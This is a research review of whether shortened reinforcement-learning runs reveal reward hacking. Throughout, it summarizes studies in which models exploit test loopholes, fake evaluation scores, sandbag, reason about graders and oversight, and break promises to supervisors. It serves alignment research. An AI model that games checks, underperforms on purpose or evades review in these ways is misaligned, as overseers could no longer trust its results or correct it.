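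Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to training moving the model's answers away from those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the original data, the reward model learns to reward length. Writing more does improve the answers at first, but training then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length stops helping while still earning reward.

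Penalizing drift from the starting model did not change the true score at a given distance from that model. The penalty acted much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A shortened run that drops the penalty, as some researchers do to save time, may therefore drift as far as a longer run that keeps it. Model size also affects when the true score peaks. For language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, it peaked at almost the same distance, but the larger model drifted less in the same number of steps.

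Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data. It cannot hold very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinite slope there. They also caution that the formula may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and their own models were not that capable.

The same shape has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that train directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), scores on the benchmark MindEval rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising. The researchers expanded the original 30,000 comparisons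 with about 15,000 aimed at the exploits they had found, but when they retrained the reward model and ran the training again, the scores still rose and then fell.

More data may do little to delay the peak. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on how much a model can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons. The gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where K is the KL divergence, so further drift stops helping once K reaches about ln M. Doubling the data raises the value of K at which this happens by only 0.7. If K also grows with the square of the number of steps, doubling the useful length of a run means raising M to the fourth power, from 10,000 comparisons to ten quadrillion. Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit the formula closely, but they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of using reinforcement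 learning, so the calculation in steps is only a rough guide.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the same problem outside language models. They treated longer training as one thing that makes an agent better at exploiting a bad reward, along with a larger network, finer control over its actions and better observations. One of their agents learned the Atari game Riverraid with a reward that penalized jerky movement too lightly. As it trained longer, its true score first rose and then fell.

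### One coding run, from honest solutions to hacking

Tests of code can have a few large loopholes, rather than the many small errors of a reward model. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) followed a run with such tests in detail, training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The training reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known loopholes, the same three that Golechha and colleagues used. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the checks ran, or add a configuration file that changes the reported result. Its prompts contained only the programming problem and did not describe the tests or the loopholes. The true score came from the complete tests.

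At first, both pass rates rose. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the training pass rate climbed to 0.86. Beigi and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. They defined the onset of hacking as the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 25%, which came at about step 164. The hack rate then approached 65%.

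The true score began to fall about 60 steps before the onset of outright hacking. This was partly because more solutions did well on the incomplete tests but scored only between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete ones. A researcher who tracked only the hack rate would not have counted these solutions.

What a researcher would have concluded from a shorter version of this run depends on where it stopped:

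- At step 50, solutions that passed both sets of tests were the main kind of success, and both pass rates were on their way up. The obvious conclusion would have been that the flawed tests did no harm.
- At step 100, the true pass rate was at its best. A researcher could reasonably have recommended this checkpoint for use. Recommending the training procedure for a longer run would have been a mistake.
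- At step 150, the conclusion would have depended on the measurements. The training reward still suggested progress, and the hack rate had not met the criterion for onset. Only the complete tests would have shown that the model was getting worse at the task.

In an ordinary training run, nobody has a complete set of tests in reserve for every task, because anyone who had one would train on it.

### Signs that came before the hacking

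Beigi and colleagues also looked for changes in the model before it hacked often. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same programming tasks with the same finished solutions, some honest and some not, and asked about three things:

- whether the solution really solves the task (self-assessment);
- whether a limited test program would accept it (recognition of the grader);
- whether there is a specific way in which it could pass such a test while failing the task (reasoning about exploits).

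Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and their labels agreed with human labels 92% of the time in a check of 600 examples. With a threshold of 0.25 for each measure, self-assessment appeared at about step 27, recognition of the grader at 47, and reasoning about exploits at 103, about 60 steps before sustained hacking. A measure combining all three passed 0.35 near step 124, which makes it a candidate for forecasting. It also rose before misconduct outside coding.

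The model's explanations of the exploits also changed. At step 40, when shown a set of hacked solutions, it defended them as correct 82% of the time. By step 200, it defended them 14% of the time and acknowledged that they were wrong 74% of the time. In one example from step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that an object equal to everything does not sort a list, but that the tests would accept it anyway. A researcher could therefore dismiss a hack from early in a run as an honest misunderstanding.

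Reading the model's reasoning during training would have revealed less than asking it directly, because what it wrote while solving problems omitted about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when asked. But the direct questions mention a limited test program, which suggests the idea they are meant to detect. They measure what the model can work out when prompted, and some of the early rise may reflect a better understanding of code.

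The earliest signs came from the model's internal activity. Beigi and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Using these directions, they detected each of the three abilities a few steps earlier than with the questions, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Removing all three directions cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on coding problems without a test program to exploit. It also increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues do not present it as a remedy. They calculated the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after hacking was well established, so a researcher with only the first 100 steps could not have used them.

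Model size mattered as much as the length of the run. With the same training budget, the final hack rate was 8% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion. The smallest model also did poorly on the questions about exploits. A test that cut both model size and steps could have shown little hacking because the model was too small, because the run was too short, or both.

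### Correcting the reward and bringing the loophole back

At about step 180, when the hack rate had reached 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the model about any of the changes.

One copy trained on the complete tests. Its hack rate dropped to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and honest solutions recovered. Its score on the combined measure stayed at about 0.73, so it could still explain the exploits when asked. After 80 steps with the correct reward, the researchers brought back the flawed tests. The hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

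Some of that speed comes from the higher starting rate. In the simplified growth model from the previous section, going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps requires c = 0.11. With the same c, a model that started at one hack in 10,000 rollouts would need 75 steps. That would explain much, but far from all, of the difference from 164 steps. The model may also have had less to learn about using the exploits. Comparing it with another model that hacks 3% of the time but has no such history would help settle this.

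Eighty clean steps would have looked like success to someone testing a repair. They show that the correct reward suppressed hacking while it was in force, but not how the model would behave in a later stage of training with one of the old loopholes, and developers often train in several stages. A stand-in run that starts from a fresh model would overestimate how long hacking takes to return in a model that has learned it before. But a short run that starts from a model with that history can be quite informative, because 22 steps take little compute.

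Closing only some of the loopholes did not help much. In three other copies, Beigi and colleagues blocked two exploits and left one open. Sixty steps later, the models were using the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of rollouts. Of the rewards they tried, only a random reward brought the combined measure back down to about 0.15, the level they give for an honest model.

### Runs that change direction

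Hacking does not always build up steadily from a low level. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on medium and hard LeetCode puzzles for 200 steps of 256 rollouts. The models could overwrite the function run_tests(), the loophole used in *Steering RL Training*. Wu and Tang describe three phases:

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed. The new tests still contained real checks, which the model's own code did not pass.
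2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the puzzles. They seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. This soon dominated training.

Both models went through all three phases with each of five random seeds. When Wu and Tang tested the trained models on new puzzles with the loophole open, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. With the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the puzzles, compared with 15.2% for a version trained without access to the tests.

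A researcher who stopped the run at step 20 would have had seemingly good evidence of safety, because the model had tried cheating, earned little reward from it and largely stopped. Such evidence is more persuasive than a run with no cheating at all, but the conclusion would have been wrong by about step 30.

Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to a shortage of rewards for honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and did not return to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer, still did. In a more direct test, they limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned in both models. This is good evidence because the puzzles stayed the same and only the amount of reward for honest solutions changed.

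They also suggest that the models learned what a passing solution looks like from honest attempts in the second phase, and that this led to better hacks. Their results don't require this explanation. GRPO would give a large advantage to a few print-only rewrites among many failures, and that might be enough to make them spread.

Hacking took over more slowly in *Steering RL Training*, after 80 to 100 steps. That study used the same loophole and batch size but a different model. Wu and Tang also stress that direct write access to the tests is an artificial setup, which a developer could prevent with ordinary file permissions.

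Easier problems can change the final result of a run as well as how quickly the run reaches it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports less hacking in coding runs on an easy dataset. To check whether the runs had ended too soon, the researchers extended all of them from 400 steps to 800. The hack rates and the models' performance stayed almost the same, so in that environment the results at 400 steps were a good guide to those at 800. Hacking or performance could still change after several thousand steps, and the result comes from problems on which the model could earn plenty of reward without hacking.

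In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The clearest case was the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on APPS, a set of programming problems. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this and say it may just be a malfunction of the training process.

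A checkpoint from the middle of such a collapse would have a low hack rate, but its reward would also be near zero, so a researcher who looked at both would know that something had gone wrong. These collapses also make it harder to choose which checkpoint to test. For most of their tests of broader misconduct, Golechha and colleagues picked a checkpoint by hand, just after hacking had peaked. If they had used the last checkpoint of a fixed-length run, they might have tested a model that had temporarily stopped hacking.

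### Grading from a list of criteria

Open-ended tasks such as medical advice have no tests to run. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Researchers don't need to plant loopholes in this setup, because the judge's mistakes already create them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. The training reward came from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics, as a stand-in for the true score. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled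 off.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Over the run, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

In the first of these measurements, at the start of the medical run, well over a third of the new credit was already undeserved. The kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, also stayed much the same throughout. A short run with a good panel could therefore have shown that the judge was exploitable and how, but not the eventual damage. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with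 the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

The training reward could not show when to stop, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that was easier to obtain than the panel's score. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. Under the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

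Even the panel's judgments could be misleading when it used the rubric. For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, panel members using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. If the true score uses the same incomplete rubric as the training reward, a run can look sound throughout.

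*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) followed similar runs for 600 steps. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge graded the model on questions from outside the training set. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about three points, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much more, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The paper argues that a judge's fixed bias would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, but acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors might change as the model changes.

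They countered this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion earns reward every time. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way ended near 53%, about seven points above the ordinary run. The two versions' peak scores were only about two points apart on science questions and nearly equal on medical questions. A trial stopped at step 200 would have given little reason to adopt the method, because most of its benefit came later.

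How long a run looks sound also depends on how an exploit relates to doing the task properly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* planted four biases in a judge, one at a time, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task. The paper counted hacking as having started once the extra reward from the bias and the share of high-scoring answers that exploited it had both passed set thresholds. Six of the eight combinations of bias and task led to hacking, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478, so a 200-step run would have caught three. The other two showed no hacking by the end, and the researchers suspect that the model would have needed many more steps to find those biases.

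When the judge favored certain words, hacking began at step 116 in training on following instructions but not until step 460 in training on health questions. To explain such differences, the researchers checked whether answers with the rewarded feature tended to be good or bad in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. In the three runs where hacking began earliest, the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. In the two where it began latest, the odds of a good answer having the feature were only a little over half those for a bad one. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. While the model is still learning to do the task properly, training favors good answers, so a feature found mostly in bad ones gains little or even becomes rarer. Real progress on the task early in a run may therefore help delay the hacking.

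## What checkpoints from large training runs show

There is less evidence from production-scale models than from small runs, because developers rarely share intermediate checkpoints. Outside researchers can usually compare only finished models, one trained with a lot of reinforcement learning and one with little.

### Related models with and without heavy reinforcement learning

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in a sandbox with a command line, Python and a set of files. One task is to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, but a folder beside the log contains the answers. Another is to train and evaluate a small classifier, but the program that checks the submission looks only for a model file and three scores. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read that program, made up the scores and saved an empty file as the model. Thaman detected such exploits from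 logs of every command and file access, and recorded them separately from whether the answer was right.

The most important comparison here is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pre-training data. V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pre-training into 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four task families, where R1-Zero's rate ranged from 12.1% to 15.8% and V3's from 0.4% to 0.8%. V3's rates for each family are best read as "almost none", because they are lower than the roughly 1.7% that a single exploit would produce in the described sample of ten instances per family with six steps each.

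Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not just in the amount of reinforcement learning. V3, unlike R1-Zero, was trained on examples of how an assistant should behave, and this training may explain some of the gap by holding V3's rate down. The relative gap was smaller on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, making R1-Zero about six times as likely as V3 to use an exploit, compared with 23 times on the standard tasks.

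A second comparison found a smaller difference. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models in eight settings. In one setting, the model must complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the model can score well by inventing an answer. In every pair, the model with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was 56% from DeepSeek-V3 to R1, which had further stages of training that R1-Zero lacked. On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in coding settings and by 43% in the others.

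Part of this increase may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models with less reinforcement learning sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings for hacking to be possible. A low hacking rate in such a model is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more capable.

Neither comparison can show when the behavior began. Suppose that R1-Zero started at V3's hacking rate of 0.6% and reached 13.9% at step 10,400. In the simplified growth model from earlier, the log-odds of hacking would have to rise by 3.29. If that took the whole run, the rise per step, c, would be about 0.0003, and the rate at step 5,200 would be 3%. If c were 0.05, the same rise would take only 66 steps, which could have come at any point in the run. The rate could also have climbed far above 13.9% and come back down. A 200-step copy would show all of the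 rise if it came in the first 66 steps and almost none if it was spread over the whole run, and the two finished models are consistent with both. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether exploit rates jump at certain points in training or grow smoothly.

### Checkpoints from the training of o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied a series of checkpoints from a single run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. The checkpoints cover part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The researchers label them as early or late without giving step numbers, so the results show the order in which things changed but not the minimum length for a shortened run.

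The researchers gave the checkpoints two groups of tests. The alignment evaluations put the model in situations where it might lie, hide its abilities or break a rule. The capability evaluations were hard engineering tasks from OpenAI's internal collection. A monitor then read the model's written reasoning and flagged certain kinds of thought.

One of these was awareness of being in an alignment evaluation, as when the model writes that a scenario looks like an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment evaluations, although the model had not trained on alignment environments. It stayed at zero on the capability evaluations, so the model had not begun to call everything an alignment test.

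The other was metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario given to the model. In an impossible coding task, for example, a late checkpoint's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after submission and catch its workaround. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if it is wrong about the grading or doesn't treat the situation as a test. Metagaming increased on both groups of evaluations, so this change was broader than the rise in evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report similar increases in OpenAI's more recent training runs.

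In Log Falsification, where the model runs a facility and faces penalties unless it falsifies records, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. That makes the rise hard to attribute to longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader. The model also did not become noticeably better at telling real conversations from tests when asked afterwards. The researchers suggest that it became more inclined to think about oversight, rather than more able to recognize it.

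The change over training also depended on the model's incentives. In the Sandbagging QA environment, the model answers questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. Reasoning about the evaluation increased considerably over training in this version, but not in a second version where a score below the threshold blocks deployment. A researcher comparing early and late checkpoints on only the second version could have found no significant change.

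The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in its early reasoning but became more common later, and the model increasingly used them to mean some form of outside grading or oversight. The researchers had to read many samples by hand to notice this. A monitor that searches for keywords chosen from a shortened run could easily miss the same kind of reasoning in a full-length run.

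### Less change in conduct

The model's actions changed less clearly than its reasoning. In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the model privately answers a survey about which upgrades it wants. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking, so the model has a reason to change its answers. Over training, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered a wider range of ideas about what the environment might reward. Its rate of misaligned actions was high from the start and fluctuated, with no significant net change.

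This flat result does not hold everywhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that in many of the alignment environments, misaligned actions increased or stayed about as high as before. Where the rate was already high, it had little room to rise.

The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed stayed very low across all the training environments during this part of the run. This is important evidence against the idea that long runs always lead to widespread cheating. However, the observed rate depends on how well OpenAI can detect hacking. Developers also have good reason to close loopholes during a production run, while researchers who plant loopholes deliberately leave them open.

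The researchers also looked for emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behavior. They found no case in which the model took on a malicious persona, and no misaligned answers or reasoning on two sets of questions from Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

The study is therefore much better evidence for a late change in reasoning than for a late change in conduct. Even where both changes occur, the change in reasoning may not explain the change in conduct. The model's reasoning often alternated between several accounts of what the environment required, and the researchers could not identify a clear motive. They also tried pushing the model's internal activity toward "evaluation" or "deployment". This made its actions better or worse depending on the test, and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the misaligned actions.

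### Uneven effects of safety training

Later training, including safety training, changed metagaming much more in some environments than in others. The table compares the late checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report the rates of misaligned actions for two of the three environments.

| Environment | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
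|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In Log Falsification, both figures fell almost to zero, but the researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. In Sandbagging QA, both figures rose, and the model's deliberate underperformance seemed to come at least partly from concern about deployment or limits on its abilities. The checkpoints cover only part of o3's capability training, so safety training may not be responsible for every difference between the two models.

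An early checkpoint has little metagaming to remove, so a good result from testing safety training on a shortened run would not show that the same training works on a model that metagames in half of its attempts. The order of stages matters too. In one experiment, OpenAI gave safety-trained models more capability training, and their reasoning about the reward process increased again, though the researchers did not study this in depth.

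Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples come from different models, so the rates are not comparable.

### A conflict between an instruction and a reward

*Metagaming matters* left open what the late checkpoint would do if its instructions and its reward clearly conflicted. A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, tests this by instructing the model to give an even number while a tag in the prompt hints that an odd one will be rewarded. The researchers measured how often the model followed the hint.

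The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, and this held across different wordings of the instruction. It did not follow the hint when the tag described a cost or a loss, so it was not simply responding to any conspicuous clue. With labels such as "score" and "grade", the model exploited the hint more as training went on. The late checkpoint also followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be hard to read, after decoding it in its reasoning.

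Warnings reduced this behavior, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint after the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. The researchers then told the model how likely it was that someone would check the response. This had some effect, but the model still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. When the prompt said that a human would review the model's reasoning, the model sometimes decided that the threat was a bluff.

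This is a change in the model's behavior, but in a highly artificial setting. An odd number does no harm, and the wording of the prompt strongly encourages the model to think about reward. The environment is better suited to showing which of two conflicting signals the model favors than to estimating how often it would disobey a user in real work.

In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, commenters disagreed about why the released o3 followed the hint less. One argued that safety training had probably improved the model for mostly good reasons, since OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on an environment like this one. One of the researchers replied that when o3 ignores the hint, it often reasons at length about being in an alignment test. The researcher had not yet tested whether that reasoning caused the better behavior. If it did, the lower rate of following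 the hint would partly reflect better recognition of tests.

### Measuring reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a larger study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by changing what the model believes about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, distinguishes this from reward hacking and metagaming. A model can reward hack out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. It can also metagame and then ignore what the grader rewards.

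The method starts with two copies of the same checkpoint. The researchers fine-tune one on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both then do the same task, and the researchers calculate

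gap = rate of the behavior when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give the grader and users opposing preferences because, if they mentioned only the grader, a model might follow the grader's preference on the assumption that users wanted the same thing.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish a coding task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

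Without the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, and the early checkpoint broke its promise well over 40% of the time. Both would have done badly in an ordinary test of honesty. They differed more in how much their honesty depended on the grader, a difference researchers can see only by changing the model's beliefs. Log Falsification showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

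Højmark and colleagues also used three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four checkpoints, spaced evenly through the run, with every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Because some styles start out more common than others, they measured the gap in log-odds.

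Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever of the three other parties the grader was paired with. The estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% for all three pairings. For the three pairings without the grader, the probabilities were 62%, 98% and 84%, and the changes were comparatively small. The shift toward the grader was less clear in some evaluations. On a set of realistic programming exercises, the probability of an increase was only 60% to 81%, and on coding tasks mixed with moral dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

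The late checkpoint might simply have made better use of the documents. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, even when the researchers compared answers of similar length. When they kept only the answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference, a shift toward the grader was still at least 99.7% likely. That check used very little data, because it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten evaluations added for this comparison. All the checkpoints recalled the documents about equally well when asked directly.

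A more serious difficulty is that a simpler version of the experiment produced a different result. When the researchers stated the grader's preference in the prompt, both checkpoints leaned toward it, but the late checkpoint did not consistently lean further than the early one. The early checkpoint leaned further in two of the three prompt positions they tried. Five other tests were evenly divided. Visible signs of reward-seeking, such as saying that an action was meant to please the grader, also stayed roughly flat in most groups of tests, while metagaming increased.

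Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often treats a preference stated in the prompt as part of a test, which muddles its response. It was also generally worse at following instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers rejected the simpler method partly because it did not show the increase they expected. The simpler method's results are still some evidence against a large rise in reward-seeking, and the document method has so far been used to look for such a rise in only one training run.

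The best reason to trust the document method is that it works on models whose tendencies researchers already know. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately trained two open models to cheat on coding tests. With that training, the average gap in favor of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had also judged to have picked up hacking less strongly. Reward-seeking grew across the o3 checkpoints during a stretch of training in which OpenAI observed very little successful hacking, so a low hack rate does not rule it out.

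## Training on fewer kinds of task

A shortened run can also miss reward hacking if none of the environments it keeps can be exploited. Cutting environments may change what the model learns from the tasks that remain.

### The chance of leaving out every exploit

Suppose that a developer trains on 1,000 environments, 10 of which have a scoring program the model can exploit. A researcher picks 20 of the 1,000 at random for a shortened run. The first pick avoids the exploitable ones with probability 990/1,000. If it does, 989 of the remaining 999 are sound, so the second pick avoids them with probability 989/999. Over 20 picks, the chance of avoiding them all is

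(990/1,000) × (989/999) × ... × (971/981) = 0.816

About 82% of such runs would therefore include no exploitable environment.

| Environments in the shortened run | Chance that none is exploitable |
|---|---|
| 20 | 82% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 260 | 5% |

Running longer on the same 20 environments helps only if at least one of them has an exploit that is rare. If the scoring in all 20 is sound, no rollout can contain an exploit. Ten runs on the same 20 still have an 82% chance of missing every exploit. Ten runs on ten different sets of 20 cover 200 environments and reduce that chance to 11%, although each run must also be long enough for the model to find and adopt an exploit.

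Extra steps on a small set of tasks may stop changing the model. For *RLVE* (2025), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues built 400 environments that generate their own problems, such as sorting a list or filling in a Sudoku grid. When they trained a model on one of these with the difficulty fixed at a low level, it eventually mastered the hardest problems it was given. Every attempt at a problem then earned the same reward, so training could no longer reinforce anything, including an exploit that earned full marks. They also started from a model whose progress had stalled on a set of about 136,000 problems. A further 3,600 GPU hours on the same problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 GPU hours on the 400 environments raised it by 3.37.

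If the researcher's 20 environments include an exploitable one, they will probably include only one. The chance of exactly one is 17%, and the chance of two or more is under 2%. With tasks divided evenly, that environment would get 5% of the rollouts, compared with 0.1% in the full-length run, so the model would attempt it 50 times as often per step. The model could start hacking there much earlier than in the full-length run, but it would get no practice with the other nine exploits.

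The calculation also assumes that the researcher picks environments at random. A researcher who picks the ones that are best tested and need the least compute will probably miss exploits more often than the table shows. Planting loopholes on purpose would keep the researcher from missing them at all.

### How a few unusual levels changed a learned goal

Removing a small share of tasks can change what a model learns from all the others. The best-known evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the main experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million timesteps (moments of play, not weight updates).

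When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. Going right had earned just as much reward in training as going to the coin. The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing its place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ignored the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

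An agent that always goes right will hit many coins by accident, so its success rate can look respectable. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.13% of the randomized levels, only 3.63% above the expected rate. That excess may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The variation did not have to cover every possibility. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins wherever they were placed. But a little variety was not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

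A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), varied the share of unusual levels over a much wider range, from 0.001% to 10%, while holding the length of training fixed. It used three maze games with a mouse. The cheese is usually in the corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is normally sensible. With standard training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until unusual levels made up about 10% of levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Substantially longer training in the dish game made the mouse only slightly more robust.

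The reason is partly arithmetic. Put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different behavior. Pursuing the wrong goal costs nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

average loss from the wrong goal ≤ α

When α is 1%, learning the right goal can raise the average score by at most 0.01, so a run that ends within 0.01 of the best possible score may never have learned it. More training can in principle close that gap, but there is little reward for doing so.

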